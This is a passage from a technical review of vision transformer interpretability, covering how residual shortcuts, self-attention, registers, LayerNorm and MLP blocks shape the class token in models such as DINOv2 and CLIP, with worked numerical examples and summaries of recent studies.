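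Linear probes suggest that the class token carries some class information before the final layers. In a ViT-B/32 that Raghu and colleagues trained on JFT-300M, a very large set of labelled images, probes on the class token and on the average of all tokens performed about equally well until the last several layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a somewhat different result for CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained to match images with captions. In that model's middle layers, the class token held less class information than ordinary patches did, and it overtook them only in the final layers. Treating the class token as a constant is therefore exactly right at the input but an exaggeration in the middle layers.

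CKA avoids part of the problem because it first subtracts the average over images. *Teaching Matters* (2022) used it to compare the shortcut features with the attention output in each block. In CLIP and in a ViT trained on labels, the two were similar at first and became very different in the middle to late layers. In MoCo and DINO, which learn without labels, they stayed similar at every depth. In MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches, they were similar at several separate depths. This comparison is not specific to the class token, but it suggests that the reversal in a model trained on labels may not carry over to models with other training objectives.

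### Training without a shortcut

Raghu and colleagues also tested the shortcuts by training several ViTs, each with the shortcuts removed from a different block. CKA between layers on opposite sides of the altered block was very low, whereas an ordinary ViT has high similarity between early and late layers. Removing the shortcuts from a middle block reduced performance by 4%.

This is good evidence that shortcuts cause the similarity between distant layers, but weaker evidence about whether information is lost. CKA ignores rotations, but a block can lower the score by stretching some directions and shrinking others, even if a linear probe could still recover everything. The heatmaps also compare whole layers, in which the class token is one token among many.

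Performance may drop only slightly because the patches can later resupply most of what the class token holds in the middle blocks. Or the retrained network may have adapted, for example by writing to the class token only after the block without shortcuts. Ordinary training does not require a model to restore the token from the patches or delay writing to it, so the 4% does not measure how much an ordinary model would lose if its shortcut were cut after training.

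Part of the drop may also occur because models are harder to train without shortcuts. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) separates this effect from the shortcuts' other effects and summarises earlier experiments on it. In vision transformers, training failed badly without the shortcuts around attention, while removing those around the MLPs did modest harm. With a modified attention step, transformers that had neither shortcuts nor normalisation could match ordinary ones, but they needed about five times as many training iterations.

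Later work has made networks without shortcuts more practical. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) trains them with orthogonal starting weights, a second-order optimiser and attention scaled according to depth. It also cites results in which suitable starting weights alone closed much of the gap with ordinary transformers. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) describes a report that shortcut-free vision transformers learn more abstract features and do better on dense prediction (tasks such as segmentation that need an answer for every part of the image). Vision transformers therefore don't need to carry early content forward unchanged to be useful, and doing so may even hinder some features.

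Removing the shortcuts can still narrow a network's representations. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) trained ViTs with 3, 6 and 9 blocks on CIFAR-10, with and without shortcuts, and tracked effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the representations occupy. In the 9-block models without shortcuts, effective rank fell from about 39.7 at the first block to 11.3 at the narrowest layer, while models with shortcuts kept a much higher rank. This narrowing is milder than the complete collapse that Dong and colleagues proved for pure attention, as expected in networks that still have MLPs.

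### The last block of DINOv2 in four sizes

Many explanations of vision transformers assume that the final class token is a weighted average of the last layer's patch features, with the attention weights as the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption and test it on DINOv2. For one attention head, with the output matrix folded into the values $v_j$, the class token after the last attention step is

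$$c'_L = \underbrace{c_{L-1}}_{\text{shortcut}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{0j} v_j}_{\text{patches}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{00} v_0}_{\text{class token itself}}$$

The assumption includes only the middle term. It is a good approximation if the other two are small or add the same vector for every image.

Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the shortcut term and the patch term on photographs from the MS COCO dataset, using the small, base, large and giant versions of DINOv2 (21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters). Both terms contributed substantially in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the shortcut term was far longer than the patch term.

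Lappe and Giese then measured the cosine similarity between the class token at each layer and the final class token. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low until it jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, it rose more smoothly, and the token was already very similar to its final value one layer before the end. They conclude that the giant model's last layer receives an almost finished token and makes only small corrections using information from the patches.

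Both measurements use raw vectors, so a constant could distort them as it could the norm ratio. If the last layer added the same vector to every class token, cosine similarity would jump even though the tokens gained no information about the image. The third test is more convincing because it uses CKA. Lappe and Giese rebuilt the output of the last attention layer from the patch term alone and from the shortcut alone, and compared each version with the real output. In the larger models, the patch-only version arranged the images differently from the real output. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. Only the giant model is unusual in its norms and cosines, but the CKA results show a disconnect in "the larger models", so the large model may also depart from the assumption, even if its norms don't make this obvious.

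In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found a similar late change in the base-size DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens where the model can hold global information. They measured how far each token's direction turned between layers. Registers turned slowly and settled first, followed by the patches. The class token made sharp turns late and settled only in the last of the phases they divided the network into. Every kind of token also grew longer with depth, so a late update had to be large to turn the class token this much.

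Jacobs and colleagues also added small perturbations at different layers. The class token's final direction was more sensitive to late perturbations than to early ones. If the shortcut simply carried each perturbation to the end, perturbations of the same size would have the same effect at every layer. The lower sensitivity to early perturbations suggests that later updates partly cancel them, which corresponds to a gain below 1.

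Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. When they fitted a linear rule for how the tokens change from layer to layer, the class token had the longest memory of the three kinds of token. However, they fitted the rule to averaged token states, so the long memory may belong mainly to the component that all images share, which can persist through many layers while the image-specific part changes quickly.

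The last attention step also matters for accuracy in ordinary ViTs. *First Attentions Last* (2025) found this by removing attention from one block of a ViT-B at a time, and attributes it to the classifier reading the last block's output. This is consistent with the smaller DINOv2 models, in which the last block still changes the token substantially.

### Register tokens can replace the patches as a source

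Developers added registers to DINOv2 because large models were storing global information in some patch tokens and degrading those tokens' local features. Lappe and Giese asked whether the class token still depends on the patches once registers are available. They first summed the class token's last-layer attention to each kind of token. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant models attended more strongly to registers. In the giant model, the class token attended mostly to patches for some images and gave them almost no attention for others.

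A token with a high attention weight may still have little influence, because its value vector may be short or may repeat what other tokens supply. Lappe and Giese therefore zeroed the last layer's attention to either the patches or the registers and compared the result with the unaltered attention output. Neither output included the shortcut. In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly on centered kernel alignment (CKA). This match broke down as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output.

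A classification test supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then tested it on patch-only and register-only outputs. It performed poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models, though a new classifier trained on those outputs might have done better.

Raw register vectors can also be misleading. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, which makes it look like a constant. A few huge entries produce almost all of this similarity. LayerNorm scales those entries down before attention, and the remaining dimensions can carry information that depends on the image. This explains why one earlier study found global image information in such tokens with probes, while another concluded from their near-identical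 directions that they did not depend on the image.

### What this means for attention maps

An attention map displays the weights $\alpha_{0j}$ over the patches, usually as a heatmap on the image. It shows how the last layer weighted the patches relative to one another, but not how much the patch term contributed to the final token. If the shortcut or the registers supply most of that token, the patches may contribute little even when the map cleanly highlights an object. People who read the map as an explanation of which regions determined the model's answer can therefore overestimate the patches' contribution.

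Lappe and Giese give an extreme example from the giant model with registers. The map looked cleaner than the one from the model without registers, yet the patch term was nearly perpendicular to the full output of the attention layer, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. They note that the gap is not this large for every image.

The same problem affects comparisons between images. Let $X_p$ and $X_r$ be tables of the patch and register contributions, with one row per image, so that the full output is $X = X_p + X_r$. The similarities between images are then

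$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

The attention map gives information only about the first term on the right. The CKA results show that this term is structured differently from the full sum in the larger models.

Even a large patch term may not be made up of local information. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, examined the last block of DINOv2-L without registers on 100 images. They identified the few background patches that received more attention from the class token than any object patch did. These patches received 28.6% of the class token's attention, compared with 41.5% for all object patches and 22.1% for the rest of the background. Their share is large partly because they were selected for high attention. But such tokens often hold global information, so in a model without registers,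 the patch-only output that Lappe and Giese computed can include content that did not come from those patches' locations in the image.

Lappe and Giese found no evidence of a disconnect in the small and base models. This makes these models' last-layer maps more trustworthy for showing where the final features came from, though the maps may not show which pixels are important. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scored the patches in a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and removed the highest-scoring ones from the input image. Accuracy did not fall even with up to 70% of the patches removed, and in some cases it rose by 1.2 points. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% instead cut accuracy by up to 60%. Features in the high-scoring background regions correlated strongly with the class token, which suggests that these regions had taken up information about the object from elsewhere.

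*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because the last attention map in its base-size model is not the one that best locates the object. The model applies one block repeatedly, so the researchers could follow the same attention heads through depth. They counted how often the point with the most class-token attention fell inside the object. For the best head, this happened most often around the middle of the network and less often after that, while classification accuracy continued to improve.

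According to *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), the input to DINOv2's official classifier is the class token concatenated with the average of all patch tokens. Patches can therefore influence the prediction directly, even if the class token receives almost nothing from them in the last block, and an attention map does not show this route.

### Is spare capacity the cause?

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models are overparameterised, meaning they have more capacity than their training task requires. Such a model could form a global summary before the last layer and then only need to carry it forward. The summary might sit in repurposed patches, registers or the class token. Lappe and Giese connect this idea to earlier work on classifiers, which found that classes can become linearly separable, and representations low-dimensional, before the final layer.

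The evidence for this explanation is a correlation with size across four models from one family, but those models all differ in depth, width and number of heads. A deeper model spreads its computation over more blocks, so its last block would probably contribute less even without spare capacity. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one respect, or giving the same model tasks of different difficulty.

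One of the symptoms that Lappe and Giese link to overparameterisation can also appear in a small model. Bach et al. (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, later found tokens with unusually large norms in DeiT-III Small, although earlier work had reported them only in larger models. This complicates an explanation based on size alone, but it does not contradict the results on the giant DINOv2, because large norms are not the same as a finished class token.

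Ma and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which patches take up global information by attending directly to the class token. When they blocked this attention in the trained DINOv2-L, the share of last-block attention going to the unusual background patches fell from 28.6% to 11.5%, and the share going to object patches rose from 41.5% to 45.0%. Where the last block attends therefore depends partly on what happened in earlier blocks. The experiment did not test whether the class token in the giant model would still be nearly in its final form when it reached the last block. Spare capacity could also be why training produces this pathway.

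Lappe and Giese also do not know which images lead the giant model to rely more on registers than on patches, how reliance on registers interacts with reliance on the shortcut, or whether a model loses accuracy when its final token has to come from local patches. They propose comparing models of matched complexity, one that must build its final token from the patches and one that can use registers.

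## How self-attention writes into the class token

All image content reaches the class token through attention. In ViT-B/16, each attention head's update to the class token combines information from the patches with information from the token itself.

### One head from query to update

LayerNorm turns the class token $c$ and the patch tokens $p_j$ into $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{p}_j$. The head scores all 197 tokens by comparing their keys with the class query, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all the scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. If the other 196 tokens have equal scores, a patch needs a score 5.3 higher than theirs to get half the weight.

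The head's value matrix $W_V^h$ and output matrix $W_O^h$ both act linearly, so (leaving out biases) a single matrix $M^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ can represent them. The update to the class token is then

$$a = \underbrace{\sum_h \alpha^h_{00}\, M^h \hat{c}}_{\text{from the class token itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \sum_{j=1}^{196} \alpha^h_{0j}\, M^h \hat{p}_j}_{\text{from the patches}}$$

and the new token is $c' = c + a$. The weights $\alpha$ control how much the head takes from each token, while $M^h$ controls what it writes. Since each value vector has only 64 entries, one head can write along at most 64 independent directions of the stream. New image content arrives only through the patch part. The other part reworks what the token already holds, and any weight the token gives itself is unavailable to the patches.

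*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) uses this sum to describe what individual heads write. It maps each term into the space where CLIP compares images with captions, then looks for matching text. For one head in a ViT-L, the best matches include "a charcoal gray color" and "image with a red color". For another, they include descriptions of images with dogs and images with cats.

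### Why attention cannot simply replace the old token

To replace $c$ with a new vector $n$, the update would have to equal $n - c$, which means cancelling the old token exactly. LayerNorm prevents this in general, because $c$ and $2c$ are identical after LayerNorm and so produce the same update $a$ when the patches are the same. The results, $c + a$ and $2c + a$, still differ by $c$. Training could tune the weights to cancel a token of one particular length, but the same weights would leave a remainder at any other length.

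New content therefore shares the stream with old content, which can make the new content harder to read. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) measured this for the patch tokens in CLIP's last block by averaging the features inside an object's bounding box and comparing the result with the text embeddings of category names. In ViT-B/16, the attention update alone matched the correct category for 35.7% of objects. After the shortcut added the old content, the sum matched for only 15.1%. The class token may be less affected, because CLIP directly trains only the class token to match text.

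### Reinforcing and cancelling the same signal

Attention can still cancel content along one direction. Take a single head and tokens with only two entries, and leave out LayerNorm. The class token is $c = (2, 0)$, where the first entry is the stored signal, and the two patches are $p_1 = (4, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 4)$. Scores of 0.69 for the class token and 0 for each patch give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted average of the three tokens is

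$$0.5\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (2, 1)$$

If $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, the update is $(2, 1)$ and the new class token is $(4, 1)$, so the signal doubles. If $M$ instead reverses the sign of the first entry, the update is $(-2, 1)$ and the new token is $(0, 1)$, so the signal disappears, even though the two heads have identical attention maps.

Reaching zero does not mean the information is gone. Suppose another image has a signal of 1 instead of 2, with the same patches and weights. The table compares the two images for three values of $\lambda$, the factor by which $M$ multiplies the first entry.

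| $\lambda$ | New signal if the old one was 2 | New signal if the old one was 1 | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The remaining difference equals the gain, which here is $1 + \alpha_{00}\lambda$. Only $\lambda = -2$ erases the signal, although it leaves the entry at −2 rather than 0. A class token that gives itself 1% of its attention would need $\lambda = -100$ to erase the signal. Erasure is easier if the patches hold copies of the signal. If the first entry of $p_1$ is always twice that of the class token, $\lambda = -1$ brings the signal to zero for every image. This example keeps the attention weights fixed, but in a real head the signal can also change the query and therefore the weights.

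Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, derive a similar rule for all tokens together. They analyse a simplified network without LayerNorm or MLPs that applies the same attention matrix and value projection in every layer. Each layer multiplies a pattern of content by

$$1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A$$

where $\lambda^H$ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output matrices and $\lambda^A$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix. The largest $\lambda^A$ is 1, and it belongs to content that all tokens share. A negative $\lambda^H$ can therefore shrink shared content faster than it shrinks the differences between tokens. Without the shortcut, the factor is only $\lambda^H \lambda^A$, shared content always dominates in the end, and the tokens converge.

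Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens became more alike with depth in several trained ImageNet models, including ViT-B and ViT-L, but less alike in a tiny ViT trained on CIFAR. They measured tokens in general, so we can't tell from their results how often an attention head cancels a signal in the class token.

### Where the class token attends at different depths

*HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's class-token attention maps between every pair of layers and found two groups. In ViT-L, the maps in layers 1–12 resembled one another, and so did those in layers 13–24, but the two groups had little in common. In ViT-B, the split came after layer 6.

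Li and colleagues also traced the attention through ViT-L for two images. It first spread widely, often over textures and backgrounds such as sky or water, and then settled on the main objects. Near the model's midpoint it spread out again, then abruptly concentrated on a few background patches and largely stayed there. A larger test on a dataset with outlined objects supports the object-focused stage. The overlap between the objects and the 50 patches that received the most attention was highest in layers 6–10.

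In *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?*, Chai, Cui and Wu (2026) found the same break in two ViT-B/16 models trained on images and captions, CLIP and OpenCLIP. From the seventh block on, the strongest attention moved from the object to a few isolated patches, mostly in the background. The five most-attended patches received 4–5% of the attention to patches in the first block and 35–52% in the last, compared with 2.6% if attention were uniform. Five other ViT-B/16 models, including DINO and MAE, did not show this shift, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

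The class token's content also changes over these layers. Chai and colleagues trained models to match brain recordings with the class token from each layer, then used the recordings to pick the viewed image out of 200. For CLIP, accuracy peaked at 70.75% in the fifth block and fell to 47.30% at the final layer, the largest drop among the eight encoders tested. They suggest that the move to background patches may contribute to this drop. But accuracy also declined after a middle layer in the encoders without this move, so the move could explain only part of CLIP's drop.

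MAE also differs from the other models in that its class token attends almost evenly to the patches throughout the network. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured the entropy of this attention, which is highest when attention is uniform. The entropy stayed close to its maximum in MAE but fell in the deeper blocks of models that learn to give similar outputs for different views of an image. Chai and colleagues describe MAE's attention as gradually focusing on objects, much as in DINO, but they rescaled each map to its own minimum and maximum, which can make almost uniform attention look focused.

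MAE's class token also gave a much larger share of its attention to itself, while in the other models this share fell with depth. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues conclude that MAE's token mostly recycles its own content instead of gathering more from the patches. Yet fine-tuning MAE for classification increased the share further, while making the remaining attention more selective. A model can therefore classify well even when its class token attends heavily to itself, and MAE's weakness is more likely that the token doesn't select among patches. MAE's reconstruction loss applies only to patches, so it does not directly train the class token to summarise the image.

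### What CLIP's late attention writes

Late attention in CLIP might write very little, despite its large weights on background patches. The weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its attention even when it has nothing useful to add. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove that, under conditions they checked in language models, a head writes nothing if and only if it attends to an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention. In CLIP ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found a few tokens that attracted attention from all other tokens in layers 11–13, around the depth of the break that Li and colleagues reported.

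Another possibility is that the background patches hold global information that the class token reads. To test what these patches contain, Li and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, only the 10% of CLIP's image tokens that received the most attention from the class token. They compared tokens chosen by attention in layers 4–8 with tokens chosen by attention in layers 12–23. The tokens chosen in the later layers worked better for coarse perception and logical reasoning. Those chosen in the earlier layers led to more accurate descriptions of objects, which GPT-4o scored at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for the later layers. The patches that receive the most attention in later layers therefore hold usable global information, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the class token reads it.

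Attention maps also don't fully show what object patches write into the class token. Liu and colleagues calculated each patch's contribution to the class token, $\sum_h \alpha^h_{0j} M^h \hat{p}_j$, and compared it with the name of an object in the image. In the last block of CLIP ViT-B/16, the best-matching contribution came from inside the object's box 65.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% three blocks earlier. For the final patch tokens, the figure was only 19.9%. Object patches therefore write recognisable information about the object into the class token, even in the blocks where background patches receive the most attention. The test measures how well each contribution matches the text, not how much of the total update comes from the object.

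### Attention brings the tokens together and LayerNorm separates them

Marouani and colleagues found that in DINOv2, attention makes the class token and the patches more similar, while the LayerNorm before it makes them less similar. A value projection with the right signs could counteract attention's averaging and prevent the increase in similarity. Súkeník and colleagues tested this in four language models by varying attention from each token attending only to itself to each token attending equally to all the tokens available to it. In most heads, more uniform attention made the tokens more similar. This suggests that trained value projections usually leave the averaging effect in place, though the study did not test vision transformers.

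Patch tokens can also move towards the class token by attending to it. Ma and colleagues prove this for a simplified network in which the class token keeps a stable direction. The similarity that Marouani and colleagues measured depends on changes in both kinds of token, so it doesn't show how far the class token moved. It also doesn't measure lost information, since tokens can become more alike when the same constant is added to each of them.

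LayerNorm separates the class and patch tokens only in the normalized copies passed to attention, leaving the residual stream unchanged. Marouani and colleagues suggest that this separation matters in the early blocks because the class token, unlike the patch tokens, starts as a learned vector. They suggest it also matters near the end because the tokens are close to the outputs used by the training objectives. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the similarity scores changed markedly about a third of the way through the network. In two DINOv2 variants, one with registers and one with extra learned keys and values in attention, LayerNorm brought the similarity close to zero rather than clearly below it.

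The two kinds of token also have different large dimensions, and in the variant with extra keys and values they shared fewer of them as depth increased. A three-dimensional example shows how one set of LayerNorm weights can use this difference. Let the class token be $(4, 3, 0)$ and a patch $(4, 0, 3)$. They share a large first entry, and each has another large entry of its own. Their cosine similarity is

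$$\frac{4 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.64$$

Suppose LayerNorm's learned weights are $\gamma = (0.25, 1, 1)$. If we leave out the subtraction of the mean and the learned offset $\beta$, the tokens become $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$, up to a common scale. Their similarity is now

$$\frac{1 \times 1}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

A second patch, $(4, 0, 2)$, still has a similarity of about 0.99 with the first patch after the same step. LayerNorm has therefore separated the class token from the patches without separating the patches from each other. Large weights on dimensions where the class token and the patches have opposite signs can make their similarity negative.

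This separation also affects what attention can write. A shared value matrix can pass on the third entry, which only patches use, and ignore the second, which only the class token uses. The head would then write patch content into the class token, but little of the class token's own content. Marouani and colleagues retrained models with separate layers for the two kinds of token, but they measured similarity and did not test this effect on the values.

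### Restricting what attention may write

Murphy made the amount of information that attention writes something that training can limit. The experiment used ViT-Tiny, which has 12 blocks with three heads each, and placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. For each token, the bottleneck turns the head's output $\Delta$ into a bell-shaped distribution $q(z \mid \Delta)$ and draws a random sample $z$ from it. A small decoder turns the sample back into an update, which then passes through the output projection into the stream. Training minimises

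$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and the sum covers every head and token. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution is from a fixed standard one. If it is zero for every input, the sample carries no information about the head's output. On average it gives an upper limit on the information transmitted, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The coefficient $\beta$ here is a price on information, unrelated to LayerNorm's offset.

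Varying $\beta$ produced models between the one without attention and the ordinary network, whose accuracies differ by 9 percentage points. About one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the model without attention, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the information. With $\beta = 0$, the bottlenecks remained but information was not penalized, and accuracy came within about 1 point of the ordinary network.

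The penalty $\beta$ also determined how many heads wrote anything. All 36 heads were active at $\beta = 0.01$, 14 at $\beta = 1$, four at $\beta = 4$ and only one at $\beta = 10$. That one head was in the last block and seemed to detect patches that repeat elsewhere in the image. When Murphy pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch into an image, the head's message shifted further with each increase. Models from three separate training runs all developed a head of this kind.

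These models classify by averaging their patch tokens rather than reading a class token, so the results are limited evidence about how class tokens behave. Each patch already holds local evidence before attention acts, so attention only has to add context. A class token starts with no such evidence. To identify one of 100 equally common classes without error, it would have to receive at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats through attention. If a classifier read only the class token, the repetition head could not help it by writing to patches in the last block, because no later attention step could move that information to the class token.

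## How MLP blocks rewrite the token, compared with attention

After each attention step, an MLP step changes the class token again. It can strengthen, remove or rearrange the content that attention added. Studies seem to disagree about whether MLPs or attention contribute more to the final token, partly because they measure different things.

### One neuron as a detector and a write

Each of the 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, in a ViT-B/16 MLP has a read vector $r_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which together act as a detector, and a write vector $w_i$. If $\hat{c}$ is the class token after the attention step and LayerNorm, the MLP's update is

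$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \mathrm{GELU}(r_i \cdot \hat{c} + b_i)\, w_i$$

plus a constant. GELU returns almost exactly its input when the input is well above zero, and almost nothing when it is well below. A neuron therefore adds its write vector in proportion to how well the token matches its read vector, and adds almost nothing if there is no match. Vilas and colleagues follow earlier work on language models and call these pairs keys and values, but they are not the keys and values that attention computes from tokens.

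Suppose the token's component along direction $u$ is 3 for images with fur and 0 for the rest. Ignoring LayerNorm, a neuron with read vector $r = u$ and no bias outputs about 3 for images with fur and 0 for the rest. Its effect on the fur signal then depends on its write vector. In the table, $v$ is a direction perpendicular to $u$ along which the token's component was 0 before the update.

| Write vector | Along $u$ afterwards | Along $v$ afterwards | Effect on the signal |
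|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 6 | 0 | Strengthened |
| $-u$ | 0 | 0 | Erased |
| $v$ | 3 | 3 | Copied |
| $v - u$ | 0 | 3 | Moved |

Images without fur stay at 0 throughout. If they started at −3 along $u$ instead, the neuron that writes $-u$ would bring images with fur to 0 and leave the others at −3, because GELU is almost zero at −3. The gap would shrink from 6 to 3, and erasing the signal would require another neuron that reads $-u$ and writes $u$.

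An MLP can erase a signal in the class token more easily than attention can, because each MLP neuron takes the whole token as input. If an attention head gives the class token 1% of its attention, the token's own content gets a weight of only 1% in the head's output. LayerNorm limits exact cancellation by either MLPs or attention to token vectors of one particular length.

### Why the nonlinearity mixes signals

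Now suppose the component along direction $e$ is 3 for images with grass and 0 for the rest, and a neuron has $r = u + e$ and a bias of −3. If an image has only fur or only grass, the neuron's input and output are both 0. If it has both, the input is 3 and the output is about 3.

If this neuron's write vector is $-u$, it erases the fur signal only in images with grass. An image with fur and grass then has the same values along $u$ and $e$ as an image with grass alone, so no probe of those two directions can distinguish them. If the write vector is $v - u$, the neuron moves the fur signal to $v$ in images with grass and leaves it along $u$ in the others. A new linear probe can recover the signal by adding the two components, but a fixed readout of $u$ does not detect fur in images with grass.

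The neuron's output also can't be divided into a fur part and a grass part. Removing either the fur or the grass lowers the output from 3 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. Attention's update is easier to divide, because once the attention weights are fixed, it is a sum with one term for each token. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2024), a study of attention heads in CLIP, BLIP, ViT and DINOv2, describes MLP outputs as more entangled and harder to interpret because each MLP mixes the outputs of several heads.

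### Class directions in the write vectors

Vilas and colleagues looked for class information in the weights and updates of seven vision transformers. Three were the standard ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and 24-block ViT-L/16. The other four were variants of ViT-B/16: one fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one trained on cleaner labels, one with an extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes, and one that averages its patches instead of using a class token. The test images came from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlined objects, with five images per class.

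To study the weights, the researchers compared every write vector with every row of the final classifier, after scaling both to length 1, and recorded the best match for each class in each layer. An attention step also has write vectors, the 768 directions in its output matrix. In deeper blocks, both MLPs and attention matched the classes better than a network with random weights did, and the MLPs reached higher peaks. An MLP has four times as many write vectors, but this gives it only a small advantage, since the expected best match among random vectors in 768 dimensions rises from about 0.11 to 0.13.

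Some write vectors in block 11 favoured groups of related classes. One in ViT-B/32 favoured racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. One in ViT-B/16 favoured guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster, but also catamaran. The model that averages its patches did not show this pattern, perhaps because it spreads class information over many write vectors.

All tokens share these weights, so a write vector that favours a class may act mostly on patches. To learn what happens to the class token, we need to look at the updates it receives.

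### Class updates on real images

Vilas and colleagues next projected each step's update and its input onto the classes. They counted the tokens for which the update had a higher score for the correct class than the input did. Attention was above chance in at least some blocks, and its scores were generally higher for the class token than for patches. This difference is partly unavoidable, because the class token gets class information only through attention. MLPs were below chance except for a peak around the penultimate block, and the averaging model lacked this peak.

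A result below chance does not show that the MLPs worked against the correct class, because the printed formula compares the update's score with the input's score rather than comparing the stream's scores before and after the step. If a token enters with a score of 5 and the update adds 2, the stream's score rises to 7, but the formula counts this as a failure because 2 is less than 5.

The researchers also compared the top class of each update with that of the stream. In early blocks, the stream's top class usually came from a combination of attention, MLP and older content, rather than matching any one of them. In later blocks, it matched individual updates more often. Matches with attention peaked in the last block. In the 12-block models with a class token, matches with MLPs peaked in block 11.

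Vilas and colleagues attribute the peak in block 11 to its MLP being the last one that can update the patches before the class token attends to them for the final time. They add that the final MLP can influence the classification only in the averaging model. This is true of its effect on the patches, but in the other models the final MLP also updates the class token just before it is passed to the classifier. Their explanation therefore fits the patches better than the class token.

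Their conclusion that attention makes weaker but more widespread class updates is also about patches. For each token, they took the five write vectors with the largest coefficients and checked whether these favoured the correct class. Attention's vectors did so more often than the MLPs' in early blocks. Attention peaked in the last blocks and the MLPs in the penultimate ones. Attention's peaks were generally higher, so it promoted the correct class in more patches even though its write vectors matched the classes less closely.

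MLPs also relied more on individual neurons than attention did. In the penultimate MLPs, the update's top class was also the top class of one of the five most active neurons in 50–70% of cases. In late attention steps, the update's top class matched none of the five largest contributors in more than 70% of cases, except in the CIFAR-100 model. In every model except the averaging one, the penultimate MLPs' strongest write vectors favoured the correct class more often when the model classified the image correctly. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing the neurons changed the answers.

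### Direct contributions to CLIP's output

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* measures contributions to the class token at the output. CLIP multiplies the final class token by a matrix $P$ to get the vector that it compares with text. Because the class token is a sum, this vector is one too:

$$P c_L = P c_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P m_\ell$$

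The final LayerNorm would normally prevent this split, so the researchers fix its mean and standard deviation at their values from the actual run. This turns LayerNorm into a linear map plus a constant for each image.

They then replaced all the MLP terms $P m_\ell$ with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. This removes any information the MLP terms carry about a particular image. In a further test, they also averaged what the class token receives by attending to itself. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each of three CLIP models classified correctly by comparing the images with text descriptions of the classes.

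| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms averaged | Self-attention of the class token averaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Averaging the attention terms of all but the last four blocks also had little effect, while averaging those of the last four greatly reduced accuracy. So almost all the image-specific content that directly reaches the output comes from the patches, through attention in the last four blocks.

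CLIP still needs its MLPs. This experiment runs the network normally, then changes only the terms of the final sum. The input to later blocks therefore still includes the MLP updates, and anything the MLPs contribute through those blocks counts as a contribution from attention.

### From MLPs through later attention

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced this route for individual neurons. Suppose that neuron $n$ in block $\ell$ has output $p_j$ at token $j$, so that it adds $p_j w_n$ to that token. Each later head $h$ passes some of this to the class token, in proportion to the attention weight $\alpha_{0j}$. Leaving out LayerNorm, the neuron's contribution to the output by this route is

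$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell' > \ell} \sum_h \sum_j p_j\, \alpha^{\ell',h}_{0j}\, P M^{\ell',h} w_n$$

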